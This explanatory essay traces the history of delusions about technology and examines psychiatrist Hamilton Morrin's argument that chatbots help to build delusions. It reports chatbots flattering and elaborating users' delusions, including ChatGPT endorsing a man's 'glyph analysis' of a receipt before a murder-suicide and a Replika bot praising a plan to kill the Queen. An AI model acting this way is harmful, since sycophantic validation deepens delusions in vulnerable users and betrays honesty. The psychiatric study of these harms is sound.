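# Hamilton Morrin on delusions about technology and what makes chatbots different

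## Delusions about technology before chatbots

Hamilton Morrin is a psychiatrist at the South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust and a doctoral fellow at King's College London. He co-leads the research group LAMBDA (Looking After Minds and Brains in the Digital Age). In *The AI Echo Chamber* (2026), a notice for one of his talks, JMIR Publications describes his subject as the effect of AI chatbots on users' beliefs, behaviour and mental health. Much of this work concerns people whose delusions began or grew during long conversations with a chatbot. Doctors have recorded delusions about machines for more than two hundred years, so these cases raise the question of whether a delusion involving a chatbot is just the old kind with a new subject.

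A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps despite strong evidence against it. Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality that can include delusions, hallucinations (such as hearing voices when nobody is speaking) and disordered thinking. A technology-themed delusion is a delusion about technology, such as a person's certainty that the television sends them private messages.

Psychiatrists also separate a delusion's form from its content. The form is the general type of belief: that enemies are plotting harm (persecution), that an outside force directs the person's thoughts or movements (control or influence), that ordinary events carry hidden messages for them (reference), that they have special powers or importance (grandeur), or that someone, often a celebrity, secretly loves them. The content is the particular story, such as who the enemies are and what equipment they use.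 The same forms recur across countries and centuries, while the content follows the surrounding culture. Burns, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *‘The algorithm is hacked’*, collect several examples from earlier research. At one American psychiatric hospital, delusions about syphilis increased in the early 1900s, delusions about Germans during the Second World War, and delusions about spies and Communists during the Cold War. In South Korea, political persecutors became rarer in patients' delusions as the country democratised. Similarly, a patient who believes that a film star is sending her coded love messages on Instagram has a very old form of delusion with new content.

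But a psychiatrist can't tell from a delusion's form and content how the person came to believe it. Morrin thinks a chatbot differs from a radio or a television in the part it plays in forming the belief.

### How far back the pattern goes

In March 2026 Morrin told the *Guardian* that delusions about technology date from "before the Industrial Revolution". Whether that is right depends on what counts as technology. Histories of the subject usually start with James Tilly Matthews's delusion about an "air loom", but that case is too late to support his claim, because Matthews entered hospital in 1797, when Britain had been industrialising for decades.

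The glass delusion is a better candidate. Between the fifteenth and seventeenth centuries, physicians and writers in several European countries described people who believed they were made of glass and would shatter. Charles VI of France, who died in 1422 and may be the first known case, wore clothes with iron rods in them and kept his advisers at a distance. Glass was then costly and associated with alchemy. Edward Shorter, a historian of psychiatry at the University of Toronto, attributes the belief's rise in the seventeenth century to the novelty of glass, and thinks delusions have always drawn on new materials and inventions. Imitation is another possible explanation, because the cases clustered among scholars, nobles and physicians, the people likely to have read about earlier ones.

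Glass is a manufactured material, so on a generous reading the belief is technology-themed and Morrin's remark holds. But the sufferer feared breaking, and the delusion involved no device that acted from a distance, no operator and no message. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026), a review of 43 sources, traces delusions with those features back to Matthews. Earlier patients may have had such delusions without doctors recording them clearly. *Rethinking Schizophrenia in the Context of the Person and Their Circumstances* cites historians who regard Matthews's case as the first unequivocal description of schizophrenia of any kind.

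### The air loom and the influencing machine

Matthews was a patient at Bethlem Hospital in London, and the hospital's apothecary, John Haslam, published his case in *Illustrations of Madness* (1810). Matthews believed that a gang of four men and three women, experts in the chemistry of gases, had taken a room near London Wall and were attacking him with a machine that used gases and a "magnetic fluid". The gang had names for what they did with it. In "kiteing" they lifted an idea into his brain, where it floated for hours while he tried to think of something else, knowing that the idea was not his. In "thought-making" one of them sucked out his thoughts and another forced in different ones. In "lobster-cracking" they squeezed the magnetic atmosphere around his body until his circulation stopped, which could kill him.

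Matthews drew the air loom and labelled its parts: levers, pedals, barrels, and piano-like keys that opened valves. One cluster of upright tubes had puzzled him until he found what he took to be its exact likeness in an encyclopaedia's coverage of electricity, where it was called a battery. The psychiatrist Thomas Fuchs, in *Psycho Machine*, points out that the air loom combined mechanics, pneumatics, hydraulics and electromagnetism, which made it about as modern as a machine could be around 1800. Delusions with magical and religious themes were slowly becoming less common at the time.

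The gang also talked to Matthews. "Brain-sayings" passed silently between him and them through the magnetic fluid, and "voice-sayings" reached his ear without bystanders hearing anything. A delusion could therefore include conversation long before machines could converse, although Matthews's own mind had to supply both sides. If his account is accurate, one part of the belief came from someone else. He told Haslam that he first heard of silent communication in a French prison, where a man called Chavanay asked whether he knew "the art of talking with your brains" and said it was done with a magnet.

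Haslam took sides in the dispute over Matthews's sanity. When Matthews's relatives tried to get him released in 1809, two physicians swore that he was sane, and eight others then swore that he was insane. Haslam spends much of the book mocking the first two. But he also copied long passages from Matthews's own manuscript and marked them with inverted commas, so the description of the machine doesn't depend entirely on Haslam's hostile summary.

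By the early twentieth century, delusions about such machines were common enough for psychiatrists to speak of a type. In *The Origin of the Influencing Machine in Schizophrenia*, the Viennese psychoanalyst Victor Tausk (1919) described the typical machine as made of boxes, cranks, levers, wires and batteries, though patients could never fully explain how it worked. They believed that enemies operated it, often doctors who had treated them. They said it showed them pictures, like a magic lantern or a cinematograph, and used waves or rays to put thoughts into their heads or remove them. They also believed it moved their bodies, gave them strange sensations and caused rashes and abscesses. Patients tried to explain the machine with whatever science they knew, and Tausk noticed that they added new forces to their explanations as popular science spread.

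Tausk's main case was Natalija A., a deaf woman of 31 who had studied philosophy. She said that an electrical machine made in Berlin had influenced her for six and a half years. It had the shape of her body, with batteries for the internal organs, and if somebody struck it, she felt the blow in the same place. She believed the operator was a professor whose courtship she had refused. By her third visit, she had concluded that the machine was influencing Tausk too.

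Tausk thought the machine stood for the patient's own body, especially the genitals. That interpretation relies on Freud's theory of dreams and on this one exceptional patient. His observation about timing does not depend on it. Patients first complained of changes in themselves, such as sensations or thoughts that felt foreign. Some then blamed an enemy's suggestion or telepathy, and the machine came last, as an explanation. Natalija A. followed part of that sequence. She said the professor turned to the machine only after suggestion had failed. Tausk admitted he had never observed the whole sequence in a single patient.

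### From radio to the internet

With broadcasting, people had a real counterpart to the influencing machine in their homes. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, note that patients in different decades have believed that radio, television or online platforms were sending them messages. Others believed that the equipment controlled them, and these delusions of control are the ones Morrin cites. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) lists radio, television, computer chips and satellites as the technologies that patients usually believe are controlling them.

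Bokhari and colleagues describe a Slovenian study of hospital records for 120 patients from 1881 to 2000, which found significantly more delusions of influence and control after radio and television arrived. The sample is small, about one patient per year. The result is hard to reconcile with the view that only the content of delusions changes, because influence is a form of delusion, and it became more common. An American study of hospital records from 1913 to 1999 found that delusions about radio, television, telephones and radar increased over the century. Of the 102 it classified, 78 were persecutory.

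Some people believe that a chip implanted in their head reads or steers their thoughts, or that a surgeon secretly implanted a tracker during an operation. One group of researchers proposed that the chip delusion was a new syndrome peculiar to modern culture. Bokhari and colleagues report that most later writers have treated it as the old delusion of control, with a chip as the supposed means.

The first published case of a delusion about the internet, in 1997, described a man who believed that a neighbour was publishing his personal information online and that the internet controlled his life. Later patients thought that they could access the internet by mind control, or that it was broadcasting their thoughts and photographs. In 2012 the brothers Joel and Ian Gold described the "Truman Show delusion", the conviction that one's whole life is a programme that other people are watching. Their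 five patients referred to the 1998 film by name. Some people with internet delusions had hardly used a computer, which suggests that a technology can become part of a delusion simply because it is widely discussed.

A small Israeli study from 2011 described three patients with no psychiatric history whose psychosis developed in connection with their use of the internet. They were lonely or had recently lost someone, and they had little experience with computers. Three cases are too few to show that the internet made them ill, but psychiatrists were already asking, a decade before ChatGPT, whether using a technology could contribute to the onset of psychosis.

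### The Los Angeles records

The largest recent count comes from Burns and colleagues, who read the medical notes of 228 adults at a day programme for psychotic disorders at the University of California, Los Angeles. The patients, most of whom had schizophrenia or the related schizoaffective disorder, entered the programme between December 2016 and May 2024. The notes recorded delusions in 201 of them, of whom 104 (51.7%) had delusions involving new technology.

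The most common belief, held by 40 of the 104 patients, was that someone had hacked their computer, phone or Wi-Fi. One man tore his home apart and got rid of all his electronics. About a quarter of the patients had delusions involving social media. One found special messages in his Spotify playlists, and another thought an acquaintance's changing Facebook photographs were a code addressed to her. Twenty-one patients believed in hidden cameras, microphones or other devices, and several thought they had a chip or another device in their head. Eleven had a version of the Truman Show delusion, including a man who said the lamps in his house were "camera lamps".

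Burns and colleagues also found that the odds of a patient having a technology delusion (patients with one divided by patients without) rose by about 15% with each later year of admission. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 31% a year, so the true rise could be steep or almost nothing. The researchers had expected younger patients to have more of these delusions, but found no link with age, gender or education.

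The study has several limitations. The data come from clinicians' notes rather than standard interviews, so some delusions probably went unrecorded. Staff may also have become more alert to technology delusions over the eight years and asked about them more often, which could produce a rising trend without any change in the patients. The patients had stable housing and insurance and were not actively using drugs or alcohol, so they do not represent people with schizophrenia as a whole. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The text reports 104 patients with technology delusions in a sample of 228, but the table comparing patients with and without them lists 77 and 154, a total of 231. The share with technology delusions is 46% by the first count and a third by the second, and it is unclear which count the yearly trend is based on.

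Everyone in the study already had a psychotic disorder, so the rise, if it is real, is a change in what delusions were about. It isn't evidence that phones or social media made more people psychotic. The study had no category for chatbots, and its records end about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release.

### Why people reach for a machine

In *Interpretations of Innovation*, Higgins and colleagues (2023) compared about a hundred years of technical change with milestones in mental health care and published reports of technology-related delusions. They argue that people use the technology of the day to explain experiences they cannot understand. Someone who hears a voice with no speaker, for example, may attribute it to a radio, a satellite or a chip. Tausk observed a similar pattern, in which the strange experience came first and the belief in a machine followed. Augustin and colleagues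 adopt the same explanation for the older delusions.

Two German researchers, Hirjak and Fuchs, argued in 2010 that machines are common in delusions because modern technology suits psychotic experience unusually well. In their account, its workings are hidden, it acts across any distance, it easily produces sights and sounds of things that are not there, and it seems to turn mental events into objects. For example, a person who feels that their thoughts are leaking out may explain the feeling as the work of a transmitter.

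This line of thought is hard to prove wrong, which is its weakness. Bokhari and colleagues concede that any new gadget in a delusion can be counted as confirmation, and that nobody has yet predicted which themes should appear with which technology and then checked.

Some fears in the Los Angeles notes began with something the technology really did, rather than with a strange experience. One patient became frightened when the name of her Twitter app changed to X, and another grew suspicious when his router reset itself twice. In these cases, technology was the source of the puzzling event as well as the patient's explanation for it. Another patient thought that Instagram was "responding to her thoughts in real time". Instagram does choose what to show based on what a user has looked at before, so she had misread a partly real response as mind-reading.

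## Morrin's argument that chatbots help to build delusions

A chatbot actually answers its user, so the user needs to misinterpret less than the patient who suspected Instagram of mind-reading. If the user types the beginnings of a delusion, the chatbot's reply may add to it. Morrin argues that the chatbot then helps to form the belief.

### The reported cases

Morrin and his colleagues first made the argument in *Delusions by design?*, which they posted in July 2025 on PsyArXiv, a site for psychology papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. They worked from news stories, which according to Sapatkin (2025), in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*, ran from April to June 2025 and described 17 cases in detail. The peer-reviewed version, which *The Lancet Psychiatry* published in 2026, covers 20 cases, also from the media.

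The cases had three main themes. Some people believed they had awoken spiritually to a hidden truth about reality, or had a messianic mission. Others thought they were in contact with a conscious or godlike AI. A third group became romantically or emotionally attached to the chatbot and took its fluent replies for real love. Morrin said in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* in 2025 that these themes mirror long-standing types of delusion. A messianic mission is a delusion of grandeur, and the chatbot romance resembles the delusion that a celebrity is secretly in love with the patient, although the chatbot, unlike the celebrity, replies.

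Several people seem to have started with everyday tasks, come to trust the chatbot, and moved on to personal, emotional or philosophical questions. The preprint argues that a system built to keep users engaged and validate them then picks up the themes they care about most. That draws them into more conversation, which strengthens the themes again, until they have drifted far from what other people believe. Because this happens slowly, delusional material may also get past a chatbot's safety measures, which might react to a sudden bizarre claim but miss a series of small steps that each look harmless.

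News stories are a poor guide to what caused what. In *Playing with the dials of belief*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) observe that heavier chatbot use, late nights and lost sleep often seem to come before firmer conviction. But they accept that the illness could be causing the heavier use, since someone whose world has started to feel strange or frightening may turn to a chatbot for reassurance.

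### Why Morrin avoids "AI psychosis"

Journalists usually call these cases "AI psychosis". In an August 2025 podcast that Pharmaceutical Technology reported on, Morrin said the term may be a misnomer, because the reported cases showed only delusions, without the other symptoms a doctor would expect in schizophrenia. But a newspaper article is weak evidence that a symptom was absent, and Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that most of the reported cases include no structured psychiatric assessment.

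The August 2026 paper adds a practical reason to avoid the term "AI psychosis". Clinicians who apply it to every such patient may overlook another explanation, such as a mood disorder, the effects of a drug or the early stages of dementia.

Morrin's term "AI-associated delusion" does not specify a cause, but he and his co-authors have defined it in two ways. In the August 2026 paper, it covers any delusion whose onset, worsening or content is linked to long conversations with an AI. Two months earlier, Augustin and colleagues had limited it to persistent false beliefs that the user and the chatbot actively build up together. The narrower definition already assumes Morrin's claim that chatbots help to build delusions, so a case can support that claim only if the conversation shows the chatbot contributing to the belief.

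### Delusions about technology and delusions with it

Morrin gave his best-known version of the argument in the same podcast. He said people used to have delusions about technology, but "now, for the very first time, people are having delusions with technology". The preprint ends with the same contrast.

A chatbot can do some of the work of building a delusion that a patient watching television has to do alone. A man who believes that a newsreader is sending him messages has to decide that the programme every other viewer sees is meant for him, work out what it means and find the next clue. If he tells a chatbot about the same suspicion, it may give him an interpretation, a name for the plot and some supporting details, all of which he can use in his next message. Morrin and his colleagues call this process co-construction. Both sides supply content, and the belief grows over many exchanges.

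John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School who specialises in treating psychosis, makes a supporting point. He told Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* in 2026 that he can convincingly tell a patient that the television isn't talking to them, because "it's a one-way medium". He can't say that about a chatbot. The clinician has to concede that the chatbot does talk to the patient, and then argue about how far to trust what it says. Explaining that television is one-way may not change a patient's mind, but it gives doctors and relatives a simple argument to use. Torous doesn't conclude that chatbots are making large numbers of people ill, and the wave of patients he expected after reading the news never reached his clinic.

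Augustin and colleagues place chatbots at one end of a scale of increasingly personalised technology. A static website shows everyone the same content. A social media platform selects a feed for each user, mostly from things other people have made. A chatbot writes each new response for one person. Many social media users know that an algorithm selects their feed, and some adjust their behaviour to influence it. Augustin and colleagues suggest that users are less likely to notice the tailoring when it comes through conversation with something that seems human.

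### The amplification spiral

In the same paper, Augustin and colleagues propose that three traits of chatbots combine to strengthen a delusion step by step. They call this mechanism the "amplification spiral", a phrase they borrowed from people who had lived through such episodes.

One trait is linguistic alignment, in which the chatbot mirrors the user's vocabulary and sentence structure. People also do this with each other, and it builds rapport. The paper cites Blevins and colleagues, who had 16 language models (the systems behind chatbots) continue existing dialogues and compared the results with the human speakers' replies. The models adapted to their partner's style in reply length, use of small grammatical words and repetition of names. In one reported case, a man who regarded Google's Gemini chatbot as his romantic partner wrote in a panic that he could not reach her. The chatbot,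 whose replies were usually longer, answered in short sentences such as "I am right here." Replies in the user's own style may win more trust, but it is still unknown whether closer mirroring makes delusions more likely.

The paper calls another trait hyperpersonalised generation. The chatbot adapts its content as well as its style, producing new material from the user's history, ideas and feelings. This trait most distinguishes chatbots from the earlier technologies that featured in delusions, because the chatbot can add people, events and explanations that the user had not thought of.

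The last trait is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It comes partly from training, because the people who rate a model's answers often prefer agreeable ones, even when they are less accurate. Augustin and colleagues think sycophancy may matter most of the three traits. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's political views more extreme and more certain, and participants tended to see that chatbot as unbiased. These experiments tested political opinions rather than delusions, so they support only one part of the mechanism.

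A chatbot could show one of these traits without the others, for example by copying a user's phrasing while disagreeing, or by agreeing without adding anything. In the proposed spiral, the traits occur together. The chatbot approves of the user's idea, extends it with personal details and writes the result in the user's style. The user's next message starts from the extended version, and the process repeats.

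One reported exchange shows how much a chatbot can add to a delusion. A 56-year-old former technology worker asked ChatGPT to search a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. A receipt, like a television programme, can't respond, so a person with this suspicion would once have had to find the messages alone. ChatGPT reportedly replied "Great eye" and "I agree 100%", and said the receipt needed "a full forensic-textual glyph analysis". It then claimed to find references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and an ancient demonic symbol. In August 2025, after months of such conversations, he killed his mother and then himself.

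The praise and the agreement are sycophancy. The list of findings is hyperpersonalised generation, because it tied the receipt to people in his life and to his existing fears. The offer of a "glyph analysis" also goes beyond agreement, because it turns a vague suspicion into what sounds like a technical procedure. It is impossible to judge whether the chatbot was mirroring his language, because the paper quotes the reply but not his message. On another occasion, his mother got angry when he switched off a printer they shared. The chatbot reportedly called her reaction "disproportionate and aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset", treating an ordinary quarrel as part of the plot.

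Augustin and colleagues took the quotations about the receipt from Wikipedia and an online database of AI incidents, so the wording is second-hand. The man also raised the idea of hidden messages himself. The exchange shows the chatbot elaborating on his suspicion but not how he came to have it.

### How the claim has changed

Morrin described the change more strongly in 2025 than he and his co-authors did in 2026. Besides calling it a first, he told Scientific American that "current AI can truly be said to be agential", which the magazine explained as having its own programmed goals. He also said that the feedback loop between user and chatbot might deepen delusions "in a way we have not seen before".

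Augustin and colleagues were more careful on both points in their June 2026 paper. They said that their descriptions of chatbot behaviour referred to patterns in generated text and did not imply agency, intentions or inner states. They called the shift from delusions about technology to delusions built with it a "working hypothesis", and said it might turn out to be an intensification of existing processes. In August, Morrin and colleagues kept the word "agent" but used it only for a dialogue system that gives users a sense of responsiveness and intention. They placed generative AI in a line of persuasive technologies that includes the printing press, radio, television and social media, but called it "arguably novel" in how deeply and responsively it interacts.

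Morrin's argument loses little by dropping the claim that chatbots have agency. A chatbot can help to build a delusion without goals of its own, as long as its output depends on what the user said and adds something to it. Dropping the claim that the process is new matters more. If chatbots only intensify an older process, the difference between delusions "about" technology and delusions built "with" it is one of degree, as the paper's scale from websites to feeds to chatbots already suggests.

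Morrin was cautious about causes from the start. The abstract of *Delusions by design?* says it is unclear whether chatbots can produce psychosis in someone with no existing vulnerability. In the August 2025 podcast, he reasoned that if chatbots were doing this, hospitals would be seeing massive increases in patients, and they were not. A conference abstract by Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), with the same title as the preprint, concludes that current evidence points to chatbots reinforcing delusions rather than causing new cases of schizophrenia. The August 2026 paper treats the chatbot, in most cases, as helping to trigger or prolong a change in belief alongside other causes.

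The amplification spiral has similar limits. It describes how a delusion might grow, but not why only a minority of users are affected. Augustin and colleagues also think the process may differ between people. In someone who already has a psychotic illness, the chatbot may feed an existing tendency to see special significance in ordinary things. In a previously healthy person, they think the process more closely resembles the way people get drawn into conspiracy theories or cults. Dupré (2026) introduced the idea to a wider public under the headline *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis*, but the paper itself says that no reported case has established a cause.

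### What Morrin concludes about risk

A chatbot could still make a delusion worse without being its only cause. In the August 2026 paper, Morrin and his co-authors treat a chatbot's statements as testimony, as if they came from another person. How much a statement changes a user's belief depends on how reliable the source seems to them, relative to how firmly they already hold the belief. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations, sounds warm and keeps agreeing may come to seem very reliable. Fast replies may also encourage longer sessions and strengthen the effect, whereas a slower pace would give users time to ask someone else or notice that something doesn't fit. Morrin and his co-authors therefore expect susceptible people to become convinced more quickly. They present these ideas as predictions and suggest testing them in randomised trials.

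The reinforcement may also be more concentrated than in an online community, where members at least share a belief and some standards for judging it. A chatbot can affirm one person's private version of a belief, which Morrin calls an "echo chamber of one". It can also continue for as long as the user does, whereas friends get tired, irritated or worried and eventually object or leave. Augustin and colleagues mention a press report of a 47-year-old man with no previous mental illness who spent more than 300 hours in conversation with a chatbot.

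If harm builds up this way, no single reply has to look dangerous. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) that risk often accumulates over days or weeks, partly through lost sleep and withdrawal from other people. They note that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has acknowledged that its safeguards become less reliable in long conversations. In 2023, Microsoft temporarily capped the length of sessions with its Bing chatbot after finding that long conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone.

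### The safeguards he proposes

Morrin and his co-authors want clinicians to routinely ask patients about chatbot use. Augustin and colleagues suggest asking how long and how intensively the patient uses the chatbot, how attached they are to it, and whether it keeps them up at night. They also suggest asking whether the patient has told the chatbot about beliefs hidden from everyone else.

When someone uses a chatbot heavily, the transcripts may show, message by message, how a belief developed. Psychiatrists had nothing comparable for earlier delusions about technology. Haslam could copy out Matthews's account of what the air loom gang said, but he couldn't check the gang's side of the conversation because the gang didn't exist. Transcripts still have limits. Morrin and colleagues warn in the April 2026 paper that two people can write similar things in very different mental states, and that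 some of the patients at highest risk say the least.

For people who have already had a psychotic episode, the 2025 preprint proposes a digital advance statement, a set of standing instructions that the patient writes for the chatbot, ideally with a clinician. It can list the themes of past delusions and the early signs of a relapse, and give the chatbot permission to intervene gently if they return. The patient can also include a message to themselves for the chatbot to show when that happens. The statement gives patients a say in their own care, but the preprint calls for trials before anyone relies on it. It also requires the chatbot to keep following the instructions late in a long conversation, where OpenAI has found its own safeguards less reliable.

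The August 2026 paper also proposes a reporting system modelled on Britain's Yellow Card scheme for the side effects of medicines. Clinicians and users would report suspected harm from chatbots to an independent body, and a standard method would help them judge how likely the chatbot was to have contributed.

Morrin and his co-authors also want developers to test whole conversations. Most safety tests score a single reply or a handful of exchanges, but harmful conversations often run to hundreds. In the April 2026 paper, they compare this with aiming an alcohol programme only at people who already have jaundice. They describe one alternative, Psychosis-bench, which tests a chatbot in 12-turn scenarios. Another AI model scores whether each reply grounds the user in reality, perpetuates the delusion or amplifies it, and records when the chatbot offers help. Twelve turns is still short, so they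 want researchers to check such tests against much longer conversations. They would also measure effects on the user, including how certain they feel, whether they will still consider contrary evidence, how strongly they want to continue, and how they sleep that night.

Stopping a conversation may also carry risks. Many chatbots refuse abruptly when certain subjects come up, which the paper compares to a therapist walking out when the discussion gets difficult. The concern is based on evidence from psychotherapy and crisis helplines, where sudden endings can interrupt a person's recovery. The paper doesn't claim this evidence proves that any particular chatbot rule is harmful, and it proposes supervised experiments comparing different ways of ending a conversation.

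## The argument that chatbots continue an old pattern

In October 2025, the psychologists Per Carlbring and Gerhard Andersson published a short commentary, *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, arguing that cases of psychosis involving chatbots are the latest in a long series.

### The case for continuity

Carlbring and Andersson point out that people with psychosis have drawn books, films and music into their delusions, as well as new devices, so the pattern doesn't depend on machines. The patient finds a message or an intention that isn't there, and the clinician has to deal with that misreading. On this view, chatbots are another medium that patients can misread. Carlbring and Andersson call "AI psychosis" "a contemporary presentation of familiar psychopathology" and think it is probably not a separate illness.

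The psychiatrists Lerner, Libov and Witztum reached the same conclusion about the internet in *Internet delusions* (2006). They described two patients with no psychiatric history whose first psychosis centred on the internet, and classed the beliefs as modified delusions of persecution, control and thought broadcasting (the conviction that other people can pick up one's thoughts).

Nielsen and Osler (2026) argue in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that a diagnosis built around AI would hide the differences between illnesses, because messianic, persecutory and romantic delusions all occur in several of them. For example, someone who is certain that the neighbours are spying on them may have schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, and these may need different treatment. A diagnosis of "neighbour psychosis" would hide those differences too.

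The argument from precedent is incomplete, though, because older media never replied to anyone. Carlbring and Andersson partly concede this, calling interactivity "a critical difference" and accepting that it may change the risk because it makes collusion (going along with a patient's delusion) easier. Therapists try to avoid collusion by combining support with gentle challenge, but a sycophantic chatbot doesn't offer the challenge.

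They also propose safeguards that a television would not need, which in effect concedes that chatbots are different. They want chatbots to detect signs of psychosis, stop validating improbable beliefs and give fewer hints of being a person. Their commentary makes a good case that chatbots have not created a new illness, but it does not rule out that chatbots pose a new danger.

### Delusions that other people fed

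A defender of continuity can also argue that people with delusions had responsive partners long before AI. In folie à deux ("madness of two"), which psychiatrists first described in the nineteenth century, a person with a delusion (the inducer) passes it on to someone close to them (the recipient). Unlike a television, an inducer can answer questions, respond to objections and come up with new evidence.

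People can come to share delusions without living together. *Shared psychotic disorder in the digital age* (2025) describes three people who did so through close contact on digital platforms. All three improved over two to three months of treatment, which combined antipsychotic drugs and cognitive behavioural therapy with cutting off their digital contact with each other, so it is unclear how much the separation helped.

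A whole community can support a delusion too. For *‘Mind Control’ Experiences on the Internet* (2006), Bell, Maiden and colleagues collected ten personal websites by people who believed that someone was controlling their minds. The suspects included ex-military neighbours, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and the Dutch government. The researchers mixed these accounts with thirty others about cancer, depression and being stalked, and printed them all in the same plain format. Three psychiatrists who didn't know the purpose of the study read them, and all three judged every mind-control account delusional.

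Bell and colleagues also mapped the links these authors made to other sites. The average shortest path between two sites was about 1.6 links, compared with 4.5 in a random network of the same size. The links also centred on a few key sites, as they do in known social groups, although the network was less tightly knit than a university karate club the researchers used for comparison. The site authors blamed different enemies but often cited the same evidence, such as the CIA's MKULTRA experiments, which suggests they were learning from each other.

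The definition of a delusion in the American diagnostic manual then in use excluded any belief that other members of a person's culture or subculture accept. Bell and colleagues observed that, under a literal reading, patients could "cure" themselves by going online and finding people who agreed with them. A chatbot doesn't raise this problem in the same way, since one user and a piece of software would hardly count as a subculture.

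Neuroanthropology's *Demons on the Web* (2008) quotes Derrick Robinson, a janitor in Cincinnati, who called finding one of these communities "a big relief" and went on to lead a campaign group against covert harassment. The same post quotes an expert, Hoffman, who said that a delusion will fade unless something keeps reinforcing it. If that is right, such communities would be harmful, but the study of the ten websites can't confirm it, because links show which sites an author pointed to, not whether anyone became more convinced as a result.

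There is less evidence about individual correspondents. The three patients in the Israeli study mentioned earlier, Nitzan and colleagues' *Internet-related psychosis* (2011), described a "hyperpersonal" relationship with a stranger online. But they also described mistrusting the stranger's aims and identity and misinterpreting information, which are different problems from having a partner who agrees too readily.

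A search engine also responds to a user's suspicion, in a limited way. Mind Hacks' *internet delusions* (2005) summarises a report on four patients, one of whom used a search engine to investigate an ingredient listed on a chewing gum packet. Her search resembles the man's request to ChatGPT about the Chinese food receipt, but a search engine finds pages other people have written, while ChatGPT wrote an interpretation for him. Responsive technology can also weaken a delusion. According to Bokhari and colleagues, a clinician and a patient in the same report used the internet together to test and disprove the patient's belief.

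### Whether a chatbot is that kind of partner

If people could already feed each other's delusions, a chatbot may now fill the role of one of those people. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) develops this comparison by describing a loop much like the amplification spiral, in which the user and the chatbot increasingly reinforce each other.

They tested the idea with 300 simulated conversations, in which one copy of an AI model played a user with some degree of paranoia and another copy played the chatbot. Over ten turns, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. No human took part, and in some runs the researchers told the chatbot to reinforce paranoia. The simulations therefore show that such a loop can occur in text, but not that it changes what a person believes.

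Augustin and colleagues accept folie à deux only as a metaphor. In the classic condition, a dominant partner passes on an existing delusion. A chatbot holds no beliefs to pass on, so the delusion forms during the conversation. They think the comparison does capture how far a belief can drift when nobody pushes back.

This reply separates chatbots from folie à deux, but it also gives some support to the continuity view. If the chatbot brings no beliefs of its own, more of the delusion must come from the user, as that view would predict. To show that something new is happening, Morrin and his colleagues need cases in which the chatbot's additions changed how the belief developed.

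Chatbots' constant availability looks like a difference of degree, because online forums are also open all night, although nobody there may answer. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions*, regard round-the-clock access, continuous feedback and emotional mirroring as distinctive features of AI. But they treat the chatbot as a new source of stress within a model from 1977, in which psychosis develops when stress exceeds what a vulnerable person can cope with.

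Tailoring is more plausibly a difference of kind. People who wrote the mind-control websites had to fit their own stories to evidence that the whole community used, whereas a chatbot can produce evidence for one person's story. A devoted husband or wife could do that too, but would have their own needs and opinions. Dohnány and colleagues note that a chatbot backs down too easily when challenged, and that a dissatisfied user can give it new instructions or start again. A person with an unusual belief once had to find or persuade a partner, but now almost anyone can have one immediately. No earlier partner combined all these features, but each has a precedent, so the difference still looks like one of degree, though possibly a very large one.

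The way people experience the influence may also have changed. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) compare reported chatbot cases with the standard symptoms of psychosis. Tausk's patients felt controlled against their will, but in some chatbot cases users willingly hand over their decisions and moral judgements. They also withdraw from other people while becoming intensely sociable with the chatbot. Au Yeung and colleagues warn that some of these patterns reflect their own interpretation. Willing surrender is also not unique to chatbots, since cult members often defer to a leader in the same way.

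### Four roles for a chatbot

Separating the cases resolves part of the dispute. Torous, the computer scientist Matthew Flathers and the patient adviser Spencer Roux have proposed four roles a chatbot can play, and Torous explained them in the Harvard Gazette.

A chatbot can be the object of a delusion, meaning that the delusion is about the chatbot. Torous gives the example of a person developing schizophrenia who decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers. If someone took the chatbot away, the illness would probably continue. Such cases follow the historical pattern, which the continuity view explains well.

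A chatbot acts as an amplifier when it makes an existing illness worse. In Torous's example, a patient who has been managing well begins a romance with a chatbot, stays up all night talking to it and stops seeing other people. Romance with a chatbot is new, but lost sleep and isolation are familiar dangers.

As a co-author, the chatbot helps develop a harmful story over time and encourages the user to act on it. Torous cites Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Nielsen and Osler report that his chatbot "girlfriend", on the companion app Replika, had called his plan "very wise". This role is closest to Morrin's idea of co-construction. A television could not have played it, though a human accomplice could have.

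As a catalyst, the chatbot triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it. Torous considers this the truest form of "AI psychosis" but thinks it is very rare and hard to prove.

The roles can overlap. Whether a chatbot is a catalyst or an amplifier depends on the person's health beforehand, while "object" and "co-author" describe its place in the delusion or the story. If a patient with schizophrenia worshipped a chatbot that also helped to write the delusion, the chatbot would be an amplifier, an object and a co-author at once. A single case can therefore partly continue the old pattern and partly depart from it.

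### The dispute over a separate diagnosis

Morrin has not used his argument to demand a new diagnosis. In August 2026 Au Yeung and colleagues set out the case for and against one without taking a side. In the case for, a diagnosis might prompt doctors to ask about chatbots, give researchers a common definition and put pressure on developers. They compare such a diagnosis to gaming disorder, whose official recognition drew attention to problem gaming.

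They counter that doctors can already record chatbot use as one of the stresses behind an episode. Some cases may also fit an existing diagnosis, acute and transient psychotic disorder, in which psychosis starts suddenly and soon passes. Nielsen and Osler suspect that many of the people in Morrin's collected cases had this condition, though they offer this only as a hypothesis. A label can also change the people who receive it, who might interpret their experiences as "AI psychosis" after reading about it online or after a chatbot suggests it.

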